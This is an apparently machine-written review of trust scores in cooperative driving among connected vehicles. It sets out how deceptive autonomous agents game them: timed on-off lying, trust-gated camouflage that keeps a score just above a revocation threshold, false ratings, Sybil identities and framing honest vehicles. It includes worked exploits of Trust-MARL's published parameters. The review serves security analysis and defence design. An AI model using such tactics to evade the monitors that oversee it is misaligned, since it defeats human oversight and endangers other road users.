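# Robustness of trust-based cooperative driving to deceptive vehicles

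## How connected vehicles use trust when they cooperate

A car on a highway on-ramp has a few hundred metres in which to join the nearest lane. A vehicle already in that lane can slow down to open a gap, or hold its speed and leave the merging car to brake. Opening a gap delays the vehicle by a second or two. Refusing often causes more delay, mostly for other people, because the merging car forces its way in and the cars behind it brake, which sends a wave of braking back along the road. Human drivers decide who gives way by watching each other, but connected and automated vehicles (CAVs), which are self-driving vehicles that exchange messages with other vehicles or with roadside equipment, can agree by radio before either one has to brake.

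Users of connected vehicles need a reason to accept cooperation. Researchers have written many algorithms for cooperative merging but have paid little attention to how each user benefits, and users may reject a plan that ignores their own benefit, as *Incentivizing Cooperative Merging Control* points out. However, a vehicle that always gives way will also do so for vehicles that never give way in return.

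In trust-based cooperative driving, how much a vehicle is helped by others depends on its trust score. Each vehicle, or a roadside computer acting for all of them, keeps a score for every other vehicle nearby. The score is a number, usually from 0 to 1, representing how far that vehicle's behaviour or reports can be relied on. It rises after good conduct and falls after bad. Many schemes also set a trust threshold, below which the others treat a vehicle as uncooperative, ignore it or exclude it. Nearly all the evidence on such schemes comes from computer simulation, as do the traffic figures below.

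### What a signed message proves

Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication is the exchange of radio messages between vehicles, and between vehicles and roadside units. In the United States, every equipped vehicle broadcasts its position, speed, heading and brake status ten times a second in a Basic Safety Message (Medam, 2026, *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*). European vehicles send a close equivalent, the Cooperative Awareness Message. A merging CAV can use these broadcasts to plan around a truck that its own cameras cannot yet see, but a false broadcast can also make it brake for a truck that does not exist.

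The standard protection is a digital signature. According to the US Department of Transportation (USDOT) factsheet *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security*, a credential system issues certificates to approved devices, the sender signs each message with its certificate, and the receiver ignores any message without a valid certificate. The certificates rotate regularly so that nobody can use them to track a particular car. USDOT training material adds that a certificate lists what its holder may send, and that the signature ties the certificate to the message, so only the holder could have produced the message.

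All of this concerns the sender. A merging car with a genuine certificate could still broadcast a position 40 metres ahead of its true one, to make it look as if it will reach the merge point first. The signature would be valid even though the message is false. Cryptography cannot reveal this, because the receiver would have to compare the claim with the road, a missing step that Medam calls semantic verification. Medam's paper proposes a defence architecture and contains no experiments, but this point does not need them because it follows from what a signature is.

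5GAA's *White Paper on Misbehaviour Detection* (2022) defines misbehaviour, the industry term for false content, as the wilful or inadvertent transmission of incorrect data. The term therefore covers a car with a broken positioning receiver as well as one that deliberately sends false data. Under ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026), a European technical specification, vehicles and roadside stations report suspicious messages to a central Misbehaviour Authority, which pools the reports and acts on them. According to USDOT, the American system puts a device that crosses a misbehaviour threshold on a revocation list, and receivers then ignore it.

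Revocation is all or nothing, and it requires an authority to gather enough reports first. A merging vehicle has only seconds to decide whether to cooperate, usually with a vehicle that is on no revocation list. Trust scores give it a basis for that decision. Xu, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Enhancing Trust Management System for Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning Methods*, define trust as one party's confidence that another will behave in a well-defined way that does not break a given policy. They note that rule-based intrusion detectors miss malicious behaviour by parties with legitimate identities. Shahariar and Phillips (2025), in *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management*, describe trust management as a second line of defence behind cryptography, aimed at authorised insiders, but they acknowledge that a trusted sender can still lie. From here on, "deceptive vehicle"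 means an insider with valid credentials that misreports, or times its behaviour, to gain from other participants or harm them.

### Where the score enters the driving decision

A cooperative driving policy is the rule by which a vehicle chooses its actions, taking into account other vehicles' interests as well as its own. Engineers can write the rule by hand or train it by multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). In MARL, several simulated vehicles drive together, and each receives a numerical reward after every step, for example for making progress, with a penalty for coming too close to another car. A learning algorithm adjusts each policy to increase its future rewards. Because the vehicles all learn at the same time, the best response to a neighbour changes whenever the neighbour's policy does, and the finished policy is suited to the vehicles it trained with. If those vehicles were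 all honest, training has not prepared the policy for a deceptive one.

The reward is one natural place to put trust. In schematic form (published schemes differ in the details), vehicle i's reward becomes

R_i = r_i + c · Σ_j T_ij · r_j

where r_i is i's own reward, r_j is the reward of a neighbour j, T_ij is the trust that i places in j, and c sets how much weight other vehicles get overall. With c = 1 and T_ij close to 1, vehicle i treats j's delay almost as its own and will open the gap. As T_ij falls towards 0, j's delay drops out of the sum and i drives for itself.

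Trust can also help decide who passes first and which vehicles the others must guard against. *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2023) simulates an intersection without traffic lights, where a roadside unit keeps a queue of approaching CAVs. Normally each CAV keeps its distance from the vehicle just ahead of it in its lane and the one just ahead of it at each point where paths cross. If one of those vehicles has a low trust score, it might be a fake entry in the queue with a real vehicle somewhere in front of it. The roadside unit therefore searches further up the queue until it finds a vehicle with a high score, and the CAV has to keep clear of every vehicle found in the search. The scores also affect the passing order. Low trust makes a CAV more cautious in this design. The reward formula instead makes a vehicle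 drive more selfishly near a neighbour it doesn't trust, which may not improve safety, so anyone building a scheme should know which effect it has.

A vehicle that receives a hazard warning must decide how much weight to give it. In most of the schemes that Shahariar and Phillips review, the vehicle assesses the sender or the message on arrival, sometimes after requesting opinions from neighbouring vehicles or a roadside unit. If it accepts a false warning, it may take a needless detour and get stuck in congestion caused by other detouring cars. The simplest way to use trust is to weight each report by its sender's trust score. If one vehicle with a score of 0.9 reports an obstacle and three vehicles with scores of 0.3 each report a clear road, the weighted vote is tied at 0.9 to 0.9, whereas an unweighted vote would favour a clear road by three to one.

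### Two ways to update a score

Designers mostly choose between two rules. The exponential average is

T(t+1) = (1 − a) · T(t) + a · d

Here T(t) is the current score, d is 1 if the latest act was cooperative and 0 otherwise, and a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the latest act. An act from k updates ago has weight a(1 − a)^k, so an act's weight falls geometrically with age. The last seven acts make up about half of the score when a = 0.1, while the last three make up 94% of it when a = 0.6.

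The other rule counts evidence. It comes from electronic commerce, where Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, wanted a statistical footing for the ratings of online traders. Let r be the amount of good evidence about someone and s the amount of bad. If every possible rate of good conduct was equally likely at the outset, then after this evidence the rate follows a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, and its expected value is

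T = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

With no evidence, the score is 0.5. Seven good outcomes and one bad give 8/10, or 0.8. To give old evidence less weight, Jøsang and Ismail multiply the totals of good and bad outcomes by a forgetting factor λ before adding each new item. Setting λ = 1 keeps all the evidence at full weight, and λ = 0 keeps only the latest item. They also weight feedback by the reputation of whoever supplied it. *On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (2021) applies the same formula to networked physical systems, with its own forgetting factors.

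Ahmad and colleagues use a variant, R/(R + P + h), where R and P are the accumulated positive and negative evidence, both discounted over time, and h is a constant representing prior ignorance. With this numerator, a vehicle with no record starts at 0 instead of 0.5. The evidence comes from checks on whether a vehicle's reported motion is physically possible, whether vehicles that should see it report seeing it, and whether it obeys the rules of the intersection.

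The choice of rule has a surprisingly large effect. The table below applies the formulas to some short histories, starting from 0.5 and weighting every act equally.

| History | Exponential average, a = 0.6 | Evidence ratio, nothing forgotten | Evidence ratio, λ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One good act | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| One bad act | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 50 good acts | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
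| 50 good acts, then one bad | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 50 good acts, then three bad | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

The exponential average with a large a reacts at once and has hardly any memory. A single good act earns a stranger 0.80, the same score that the evidence ratio gives after seven good acts and one bad. Without forgetting, the evidence ratio reacts too slowly, so a vehicle with a long good record keeps a high score just after it turns bad. Forgetting helps with that but also limits the score. With λ = 0.9, the total of good evidence can never exceed 10, so even a perfectly behaved vehicle stops at about 0.92 and cannot reach a full-trust threshold of 0.95.

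The table gives good and bad acts equal weight, but a trust rule can weight them differently. Ahmad and colleagues weight violations much more heavily than compliance, reasoning that a single act can do serious damage to trust and that recovery is hard. Outside driving, *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a test platform for agents whose interests partly conflict, lowers trust three times as fast as it raises it, with rates of 0.30 and 0.10. Such a rule penalizes abuse more heavily, but it does the same to honest mistakes, and cars with noisy sensors will be affected first.

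### Trust-MARL

Trust-MARL, a framework for on-ramp merging published in June 2025, combines a trust score with a learned policy and game theory. It is designed to handle the unpredictability of the human drivers who share the road with its CAVs. Each CAV keeps a score for each neighbour, automated or human-driven, and updates it by the exponential average. The neighbour's action counts as cooperative (d = 1) if it helped the CAV towards its own goal, so d measures helpfulness rather than honesty. A driver who blocks the merge by braking for debris would get d = 0, even though one who makes room for a bad reason would get d = 1.

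The trust score shapes the reward during training and helps determine which manoeuvre a CAV chooses on the road. There, a trust-triggered module adjusts each CAV's cooperation factor, which is how far it cooperates with the other vehicle. When T is at or above the threshold, the module treats the encounter as a cooperative game, and the CAV may yield or open a gap. When T is below the threshold, the module treats the encounter as a non-cooperative game, and the CAV drives defensively, for instance by keeping to its lane.

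A cooperative game also requires a reply to the CAV's invitation. If another CAV replies, the two can make a binding agreement and choose the moves that maximise a joint payoff. In that payoff, traffic efficiency and comfort each have a weight of 0.3, and mandatory and discretionary lane changes each have a weight of 0.2. If no reply comes, the CAV assigns probabilities to what the vehicle behind the gap may do (accelerate, hold its speed, slow down or change lane) and chooses the move with the best expected payoff. The agreement is binding only by assumption, so a vehicle that has agreed to slow down can still accelerate.

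The designers set the initial trust at 0.5, a at 0.6 and the threshold at 0.4. A newcomer starts above the threshold, so it gets cooperation straight away. With these values, the switch between games depends only on a neighbour's last act. A cooperative act makes the new score at least 0.6, while an uncooperative act makes it 0.4 times the old score, which is below the threshold because the old score is always less than 1. A vehicle that behaves well once after behaving badly twenty times therefore gets the cooperative game. Its earlier acts still affect calculations that use the score itself, such as the reward.

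The designers tested the framework in SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), an open-source traffic simulator, on a 10-kilometre, two-lane highway with one ramp. CAVs exchanged their states ten times a second within a radius of 100 metres. Standard car-following and lane-changing models drove the human-driven cars. Traffic flow was 300, 600 or 900 vehicles an hour, with a fifth entering from the ramp. CAVs made up 0, 30, 70 or 100% of the traffic. They simulated each combination for five hours after an hour of warm-up, with ten random seeds. Training began with light, fully automated traffic and moved in stages to dense, mixed traffic. They trained the framework with a multi-agent version of soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards a policy for keeping its behaviour varied while it explores.

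At 900 vehicles an hour with every vehicle automated, Trust-MARL had a collision rate of 2.5%, compared with 5.2% for a controller with fixed merging rules. Mean travel time was 700 seconds, compared with 780, and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration, which passengers feel as roughness) was 0.8 m/s³, compared with 1.5. In another test, the CAV share dropped suddenly from 70% to 30%. Traffic on the main road returned to 90% of its earlier flow after 410 seconds with Trust-MARL, but had not done so after 1,000 seconds with the fixed rules.

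Fixed rules are a weak baseline, though. A learned policy without explicit cooperation had a collision rate of 4% in the same conditions, and a baseline with trust and game theory but no learning had a rate of about 3.2%, so the margin over the nearest competitor is well under one percentage point. That competitor is also hard to identify, because the designers cite the intersection scheme by Ahmad and colleagues for it, and that scheme uses optimal control, not game theory. No real on-ramp has a crash in one of every forty merges, so the rates can rank the methods within this simulator but are weak evidence of how often any of the vehicles would crash on a road.

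For anyone interested in trust as such, the ablation study ought to be the most useful part, since an ablation removes components one at a time to see what each contributes. Its table is a puzzle. The columns bear the label of percentage reductions relative to a rule-based baseline in dense traffic, and the full method has the smallest figure in every one:

| Version | Collision rate "reduction" (%) | Travel time "reduction" (%) | Jerk "reduction" (%) |
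| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game theory only | 2.1 | 6.8 | 13.2 |
| MARL only | 1.7 | 5.4 | 11.0 |
| MARL and game theory | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| Full Trust-MARL | 1.2 | 3.8 | 7.4 |

Read literally, the table shows that adding trust made every result worse. The accompanying text describes 1.2% as the collision rate after the reduction, but describes 3.8 and 7.4 as the reductions themselves, and concludes that the full method is best. The same table can't be read both ways, and neither reading fits well with the main results, where travel time fell by about 10% and jerk by nearly half. Only the last two rows isolate the effect of the trust score, so it is unclear how much the score contributed, or even whether it helped.

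No vehicle in any of these experiments tried to deceive. The simulated human drivers vary at random, which is a much milder test because their lapses are not timed to do the most harm and they do not adjust their conduct to stay on the right side of a threshold. *Trust-Based Multi-Agent Framework for On-Ramp Merging Integrating Large Language Models* describes a related framework that adds a fine-tuned language model to coordinate vehicles across a region, and it too is meant to handle unpredictable human drivers. The first open problem that Trust-MARL's designers list is robustness against adversarial behaviour, such as deceptive agents that exploit the trust mechanism. They suggest adversarial training or robust estimation as ways to tackle it.

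## How a deceptive vehicle earns trust and abuses it

Any claim that a trust scheme is robust to deception depends on the simulated attacker's aim, what it can manipulate, what it knows about the trust rule, and how many other vehicles collude with it. A vehicle that lies constantly and works alone is usually easy to catch, but a scheme that catches it may still fail against forty vehicles that collude and lie only when a lie does real damage.

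### Choosing an attacker

*Secure Coordination for Vertiport Sequencing in Advanced Air Mobility* (2026), which concerns air taxis queuing to land, separates self-interested misreporting from malicious spoofing. A self-interested air taxi reports an earlier arrival than it expects, to get an earlier landing slot. A malicious attacker injects reports that cause congestion or disrupt the order of arrivals, regardless of how that affects any particular aircraft. The same distinction applies on the road. A merging car might claim to be further ahead than it is to save a few seconds. A designer can predict that lie by working out when it would benefit the car, then try to remove the benefit. This does not work on an attacker that wants to cause a traffic jam and accepts being delayed by it.

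An attacker that wants to cause a crash may need to be trusted only once. It could agree to open a gap and then accelerate as the merging car moves across. Its trust score would collapse afterwards, but the prospect of losing trust would not deter an attacker that only wanted the crash. The merging car therefore has to keep enough room to stay safe if the other vehicle doesn't hold the gap open.

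Most obviously, a deceptive vehicle can falsify what it reports, such as a position, a speed or a hazard. It can also earn trust through its driving, for instance by giving way whenever it loses nothing by doing so. Where vehicles rate each other, it can send false ratings. It may pose as several vehicles (a Sybil attack), or manipulate the situation around other vehicles, for example by braking in front of an honest one so that its reaction looks uncooperative. A defence against one of these methods may not stop another. For example, checking whether reported positions are physically possible will not expose a vehicle that reports its position truthfully but breaks its agreements.

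An insider also knows more about the network than an outsider, so Shahariar and Phillips consider it capable of every form of attack. How much more varies between studies. *Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2025) models deceptive members of a fleet that serves ride requests. At the lowest level of knowledge, the attackers see only where passengers are waiting. With team information, they also see each other's targets, so two of them don't pursue the same passenger. With full information, they know the whole fleet and the assignment algorithm, so they can work out which honest vehicle is about to get a passenger and intercept the job.

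In a trust scheme, the attacker may also know its own score. In some designs, a central authority broadcasts the scores to everyone. If each vehicle keeps its scores private, an attacker that knows the formula can still estimate its score from its own behavior. It is safer to assume the attacker knows both its score and the threshold.

The number of attackers varies just as widely. *IPEK* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) and *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) test trust schemes for hazard reports, called IPEK and CREST respectively. In both sets of simulations, each vehicle becomes an attacker with a fixed probability between 10 and 40%, and all the attackers know each other. With 150 vehicles and a probability of 25%, ten IPEK runs had between 30 and 44 attackers. A conspiracy that large would be surprising on real streets, but it is a useful stress test. Neither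 study covers Sybil attacks, in which one vehicle poses as many.

### Faulty and slow vehicles

Vehicles can also lose trust because of bad sensors. In the IPEK simulations, a vehicle's chance of misperceiving a hazard rises in proportion to distance, from zero at the hazard to 10% at 250 metres, the furthest it can observe the hazard from. Two honest vehicles reporting from that distance contradict each other 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If the trust rule only counted errors, a vehicle that lied rarely enough could pass off its lies as sensor errors. The pattern of false reports is better evidence of lying than their number, because honest errors become more common with distance, while lies cluster on the events that the attacker cares about.

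A slow vehicle can do serious harm without making any false report. *Provably Stable Multi-Agent Routing with Bounded-Delay Adversaries in the Decision Loop* (2025) examines fleet members that delay service by a limited amount. In simulations using real ride requests from San Francisco, unserved requests piled up once the share of such vehicles passed a threshold. Enlarging the fleet restored stable service, and it took fewer extra vehicles than there were slow ones because the slow ones still did some of the work. Poor service is therefore not enough to show that a vehicle is deceptive, and excluding every poor performer as an attacker may make the service worse.

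### Timing the lies

In an on-off attack, a vehicle alternates between good and bad behaviour to keep its score high enough for others to trust it. The IPEK simulations include a version in which the attacker switches at fixed times. Forty hazards appear and disappear on a 2-kilometre square grid of streets. Vehicles within 250 metres of a hazard report its state every five seconds, compare each other's reports with what they perceive, and send ratings to a central authority. The attacker reports active hazards as absent for the first 20 seconds of every 40-second period, then reports honestly for the other 20.

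The authority updates its scores every 50 seconds, so each update covers at least 20 seconds of attack and at least 20 seconds of honesty, and the attacker never behaves well for a whole interval. An attacker that wanted to rebuild its score before attacking again would use longer spells of both, matched to the update interval and to how quickly the trust rule discounts old evidence. A scheme that copes with a 40-second cycle may therefore do worse against a cycle of several minutes.

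An attacker that lies on a schedule also wastes lies on unimportant hazards. The severity-triggered attacker in the same study tells the truth about trivial events, such as potholes, and conceals serious ones, such as crashes. Each event has a severity between 0 and 1, and the attacker lies when the severity is at least 0.6. A variant uses the importance of the location instead, with a threshold of 0.4.

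This works well against any rule that counts all reports equally. Suppose an attacker truthfully reports nine potholes for every crash it conceals. After 90 potholes and ten crashes, the evidence ratio with nothing forgotten gives it a score of 91/102, or 0.89, although it has lied about every crash it has seen. IPEK's own rule scales rewards and penalties with severity, and one lie about the most serious class of event cuts a witness's trust in the sender from 0.8 to 0.265. Getting back to 0.8 takes 43 truthful reports about trivial events, or nine about the most serious ones. Vehicles repeat their reports every five seconds, so concealing a crash usually takes more than one lie, and a second lowers the score to 0.09. But repetition also speeds up recovery, because 43 reports take less than four minutes if the same witness stays in range.

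The attacker in the CREST study also monitors its own score. It conceals a severe event only if its score is at least 0.45, which is the revocation threshold of 0.35 plus a safety margin of 0.10. Otherwise it behaves honestly until its score recovers. Abasıkeleş-Turgut calls this trust-gated camouflage. A new vehicle starts at 0.5, so it can lie about the first severe event it witnesses. If a lie lowers its score more than expected, the attacker may still avoid revocation, because the authority revokes a vehicle only after its score has stayed below 0.35 for 100 seconds. This gives the attacker two more updates to recover.

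In Abasıkeleş-Turgut's simulations, the gate made attackers much harder to identify but left drivers' decisions about hazards as accurate as before, since the attackers had to be honest most of the time. Widening the margin to 0.20 made them even harder to identify and still did not reduce accuracy. This is only partly reassuring, because accuracy is averaged over all hazards, including trivial ones, while these attackers lie only about severe ones. Drivers could still be misled about a crash while average accuracy stays high.

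### An alternating vehicle in Trust-MARL

Under some trust rules, an attacker hardly needs to monitor its trust score. *Trust-MARL* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a neighbour's latest act a weight of 0.6 and sets the trust threshold at 0.4, so only that act affects whether the neighbour meets the threshold. The analysis below is calculated from the paper's published formulas, not based on an experiment.

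Suppose that a vehicle cooperates and defects in turn. Let H be its score after it cooperates and L its score after it defects. Once the pattern has settled,

H = 0.4L + 0.6 and L = 0.4H

which gives H = 0.6/0.84 = 0.714 and L = 0.286. A newcomer gets there quickly. Starting from 0.5, its score runs 0.80, 0.32, 0.73, 0.29, and after one more round it is within 0.003 of the settled values.

The timing favours the attacker, whose score is 0.714 whenever it is about to defect, so the CAV it is dealing with treats the encounter as a cooperative game. By the time the attacker is about to cooperate, its score has fallen to 0.286 and the CAV is driving defensively. The cooperation factor, which is (T − 0.4)/0.6 above the threshold and zero below it, is 0.52 at each defection. The training reward uses this factor to weight the neighbours' rewards and gives the remaining 0.48 to the CAV's own. If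 the attacker is the only vehicle nearby, the CAV therefore gives slightly more weight to the attacker's reward than to its own just before the attacker exploits it.

An attacker can raise the factor further by defecting less often:

| Behaviour | Score just before defecting | Cooperation factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defects at the first meeting | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| One cooperative act before each defection | 0.71 | 0.52 |
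| Two cooperative acts before each defection | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Three cooperative acts before each defection | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The attack in the first row requires no good behaviour. Each CAV keeps its own trust scores, so unless the CAVs share them, an attacker on a busy highway could defect once against every CAV it meets.

Averaging over a longer period would not solve the problem alone. If the latest act has weight a, the alternating vehicle's score eventually alternates between 1/(2 − a) and (1 − a)/(2 − a). With a = 0.1, these values are 0.526 and 0.474, both above 0.4, so the CAV would always trust the vehicle, although with a cooperation factor of at most 0.21. The threshold would also have to rise. A threshold of 0.6 would exclude the alternating vehicle, while an established vehicle with a perfect record would still score 0.9 after one misjudged act. However, a newcomer would need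 three cooperative acts before anyone cooperated with it, which would be difficult for a car near the end of a ramp.

The calculation assumes that the CAV judges every act correctly, but in a simulator, a defection that happens to help the CAV would count as cooperative. It also leaves out the learned policy, which receives a short history of nearby vehicles' positions and speeds and might react to an erratic neighbour whatever its score. The result also depends on how long an "act" lasts. If the CAVs updated their scores ten times a second, as often as they exchange messages, a tenth of a second of helpful driving would be enough to restore trust.

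### Lying about location in a ride-hailing fleet

An attacker can choose the size of a lie as well as its timing. Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, simulate a fleet in which a central server assigns driverless vehicles to passengers based partly on each vehicle's reported distance. A deceptive vehicle claims to be at a passenger's pickup point but never goes there once it is assigned the job. The server recomputes unfinished assignments every minute, so the lie can also divert an honest vehicle that had almost arrived. Keeping assignments fixed avoids this disruption, but leaves the passenger waiting for the deceptive vehicle until the request expires.

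The attackers coordinate their lies to target as many passengers as they can, preferring those closest to an honest vehicle because a false claim there wastes the most driving. Among equally good plans, they choose the one that moves their reported positions the least in total from their true ones. Francos and colleagues also cap each lie at 10% or 50% of the network's diameter, the longest travel time between any two points by the shortest route. A tighter cap lets the attackers target fewer passengers but also leaves less evidence for a monitor to find.

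The simulation covers the roads within 1,500 metres of the centre of San Francisco's financial district, with 1,026 intersections and demand drawn from real taxi records. Each run lasts two simulated days. The fleet has 35 honest vehicles, enough to keep service stable if everyone cooperates. Adding a single deceptive vehicle destabilised service when the size of its lies was uncapped or capped loosely enough. Tighter caps made attackers harder to tell from honest vehicles, and service still deteriorated.

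Here, "destabilise" means that the long-run average of passengers waiting plus all cancellations so far grows without limit. A fleet that loses one passenger a day for ever is unstable by this measure, even if its owner would hardly notice. The fleet also had almost no spare capacity, so the result does not show that one deceptive vehicle can bring a typical taxi service to a halt. It does show why queue length is a poor warning sign, a point that Francos and colleagues develop in their earlier paper. Expired requests leave the queue, so it can look steady while cancellations continue.

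The defence combines two scores. One of them, the location score, comes from real recordings of satellite positioning under attack, including about 158,000 readings from a drone and 69,000 from ground vehicles. It falls in proportion to the gap between a vehicle's reported position and an independent reference. The monitor averages this score over 67 minutes and removes a vehicle whose average drops below 0.673. Honest readings average 0.763. If a vehicle's lies are capped at a tenth of the network's diameter, its expected score can fall by at most a tenth, to 0.687, which is still above the threshold. The monitor would therefore remove such a vehicle based on this score only because of chance fluctuations.

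The behaviour score covers that gap because it is based on what happens to passengers. A vehicle gains credit for each pickup and loses credit if a request expires while assigned to it or if its predicted pickup time passes without a pickup. If either score provides strong evidence against a vehicle, the server permanently removes it before planning the next assignments. Vehicles with ambiguous records stay in the plan while evidence accumulates. In the simulations, the combined monitor left fewer attackers active than either score alone, and it rarely removed an honest vehicle.

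Removing attackers did not always restore service. Francos and colleagues also tested a planner that simulates possible assignments before choosing one. It assumes that every vehicle will follow its instructions, so an undetected attacker makes its forecasts wrong. With a 10-minute planning horizon, cancellations could keep accumulating even with the monitor running, because the fleet never recovered from the damage done before detection. A 20-minute horizon allowed cancellations to level off. With 49 honest vehicles, one attacker and a 30-minute horizon, the planner left fewer passengers waiting and led to fewer cancellations than the simpler assignment rule with the same monitor. Recovery therefore depends on the fleet's spare capacity and planning as well as on detection.

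Two assumptions help the defence. The simulated monitor compares reports with the vehicles' true positions, whereas a real operator would need an independent source, such as redundant sensors. The attackers also never serve the passengers they are given, and Francos and colleagues leave attackers that mix good and bad service to future work. Their formulas suggest that such attackers could avoid removal. The behaviour score is the good share of the evidence about a vehicle. It starts with one unit each of good and bad evidence, each reward or penalty adds 0.25 units, and the vehicle is removed if the score falls to 0.1. A vehicle that never picks anyone up reaches that threshold after 32 penalties, and since each abandoned passenger brings at most two, it must abandon at least 16. A vehicle that serves one passenger for every four it abandons collects at most eight penalties per reward, so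 its behaviour score never falls below one ninth and never triggers its removal.

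## Turning the trust system against honest vehicles

A deceptive vehicle can attack other vehicles' trust scores instead of protecting its own. If two honest cars report a crash and a deceptive car denies it, discrediting the two witnesses helps the lie as much as a good record for the deceptive car would. Once the honest cars' scores fall below the trust threshold, they also lose the benefits of cooperation, because other vehicles no longer open gaps for them.

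### False ratings

When vehicles rate each other, the simplest attack is bad-mouthing, which means giving honest vehicles unfairly low ratings. Ballot-stuffing means giving accomplices unfairly high ones. *Trust Management for Internet of Things* (2022), a literature review, also describes an opportunistic attacker that behaves well until others trust it and then starts giving false ratings. This attacker is a problem for schemes that weight each rating by the rater's reputation, such as the beta reputation system, because its earlier good behavior gives its false ratings full weight.

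The damage from false ratings depends on how the scheme combines ratings. Suppose five honest witnesses rate an honest car at 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95, and every colluder rates it at 0.

| Colluders | Average rating | Median rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Each colluder pulls the average down, and with a trust threshold of 0.5, four of them are enough to exclude the car. The median is the middle rating, so it depends on how many raters are on each side, not on how extreme their ratings are. As long as honest raters are the majority, the median cannot fall below the lowest honest rating, which is 0.80 here. Once colluders are the majority, the middle rating is one of theirs, and the median is worse than the average because the honest ratings no longer affect it. Ballot-stuffing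 works the same way in reverse. An accomplice that the honest witnesses rate at 0.20 or less would have a median of at most 0.20 with four colluders and 1.00 with six.

Colluders need a majority only among the vehicles that rate a particular car, and there may be only a handful of these. If a quarter of all cars collude and they mix randomly with the rest, they will outnumber the honest cars in about 16% of groups of three witnesses, 10% of groups of five and under 2% of groups of fifteen. Colluders can greatly improve these odds by driving together. For example, four of them on a quiet road would outvote three honest witnesses, even if every other car in the city were honest.

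In the IPEK simulations, colluders rated honest vehicles at 0 and accomplices at 1. Abasıkeleş-Turgut found that once colluders made up more than about a third of all vehicles, the authority could end up revoking honest vehicles and leaving attackers in place. Revocation can speed up this failure, because each honest vehicle removed is one fewer honest rater. In the table above, losing one of the five honest witnesses would turn a five-to-four majority into a tie. The simulations scored the scheme on a combined measure of how many attackers it caught and how many of its revocations were correct. When a nominal 30% of vehicles attacked at every opportunity, the score was 0.70 with revocation switched off and 0.56 with it on. With fewer attackers, revocation usually helped, because it removed the false raters.

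A single low rating is weak evidence of who is at fault, because an honest witness that has just caught a car lying about a crash will give it the same rating that a colluder would invent. Abasıkeleş-Turgut therefore tests each rater's credibility by its pattern of ratings across many vehicles, but that test also uses the majority's opinion as its reference.

### Votes to exclude a vehicle

Some schemes let vehicles exclude a neighbour without waiting for a central authority. In *Fast exclusion of errant devices from vehicular networks*, Moore, Raya and colleagues (2008) studied how attackers could use such a scheme to remove honest vehicles, which they called exclusion mechanism abuse. They compared two protocols, LEAVE and Stinger. In LEAVE, vehicles broadcast signed accusations, and once there are enough, the accusers tell everyone nearby to ignore the accused vehicle. In Stinger, one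 vehicle can exclude another alone, but nearby vehicles then ignore the accuser too, which is meant to discourage false accusations.

The simulations had 150 cars in a city area 2.4 kilometres square. When attackers controlled 10% of the cars and used Stinger to accuse every honest car in range, honest cars ignored an average of 21.2% of their honest neighbours. The figure was 2.8% when the same attackers only spread false information. The damage levelled off as the number of attackers grew, because a car that believes an attacker's first accusation ignores the later ones.

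Attackers that voted independently had no effect under LEAVE. Moore and colleagues did not simulate a coordinated group larger than the voting threshold because they considered it clear that such a group could eject any car it liked. They thought such local majorities were quite plausible even if most cars are honest. LEAVE was also slower than Stinger. With a single attacker that honest cars could detect from 200 metres, each car was exposed for an average of 11.4 seconds under LEAVE and 4.1 seconds under Stinger. Requiring more accusers protects honest vehicles but also gives a real attacker more time.

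### One car with many votes

In a Sybil attack, an attacker that lacks enough accomplices creates false identities, each of which can submit its own rating or accusation. In the example above, one car with six identities could lower an honest car's median from 0.90 to 0.

Signed messages do not stop one car from posing as several, because privacy rules give each car many valid identities. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a design for the American system in which each vehicle holds at least 20 certificates valid during the same week and changes them frequently, for example every five minutes. An honest vehicle uses them one at a time, but a compromised one could use them all at once and outvote 19 honest witnesses. An attacker may also be able to collect more certificates. According to *The Key to Intelligent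 Transportation* (2016), a vehicle could request a separate set from each of several issuing authorities, then report a false hazard under enough names to raise an alarm that one report would not.

*Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) concludes that any voting scheme needs a credential system that prevents a vehicle from using several certificates at once. One way to do this is to issue certificates with non-overlapping lifetimes and have secure hardware in the car sign every message with the currently valid one. *SECMACE* (2017) proposes a credential system that enforces the limit when it issues certificates, so enforcement does not depend on trusted hardware in the car.

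Detecting Sybil identities afterwards is harder because it means linking messages that the privacy system is meant to keep separate. Some schemes look for identities that always travel the same route, but an honest car then has to reveal its own route to prove that it is real. Blocking a single identity is not enough because the attacker can carry on under another, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sybil-TraceGuard*. They therefore try to trace the identities to one radio unit without identifying the driver. Fresh identities are especially useful against a scheme such as Trust-MARL, where a newcomer starts above the threshold. They can also take up places in an intersection's queue, the threat that Ahmad and colleagues designed their controller to withstand.

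### Making an honest vehicle look dishonest

Even if every vehicle had one vote and used it honestly, an attacker could still frame a neighbour. Suppose an honest car on the highway is holding a gap open for a merging CAV. If an attacker just ahead of the honest car brakes, the gap closes, and the CAV may record an uncooperative act by the honest car. Under Trust-MARL's published values, one such act puts the honest car below the threshold, whatever its record. This follows from the formula, but Trust-MARL's designers did not test it.

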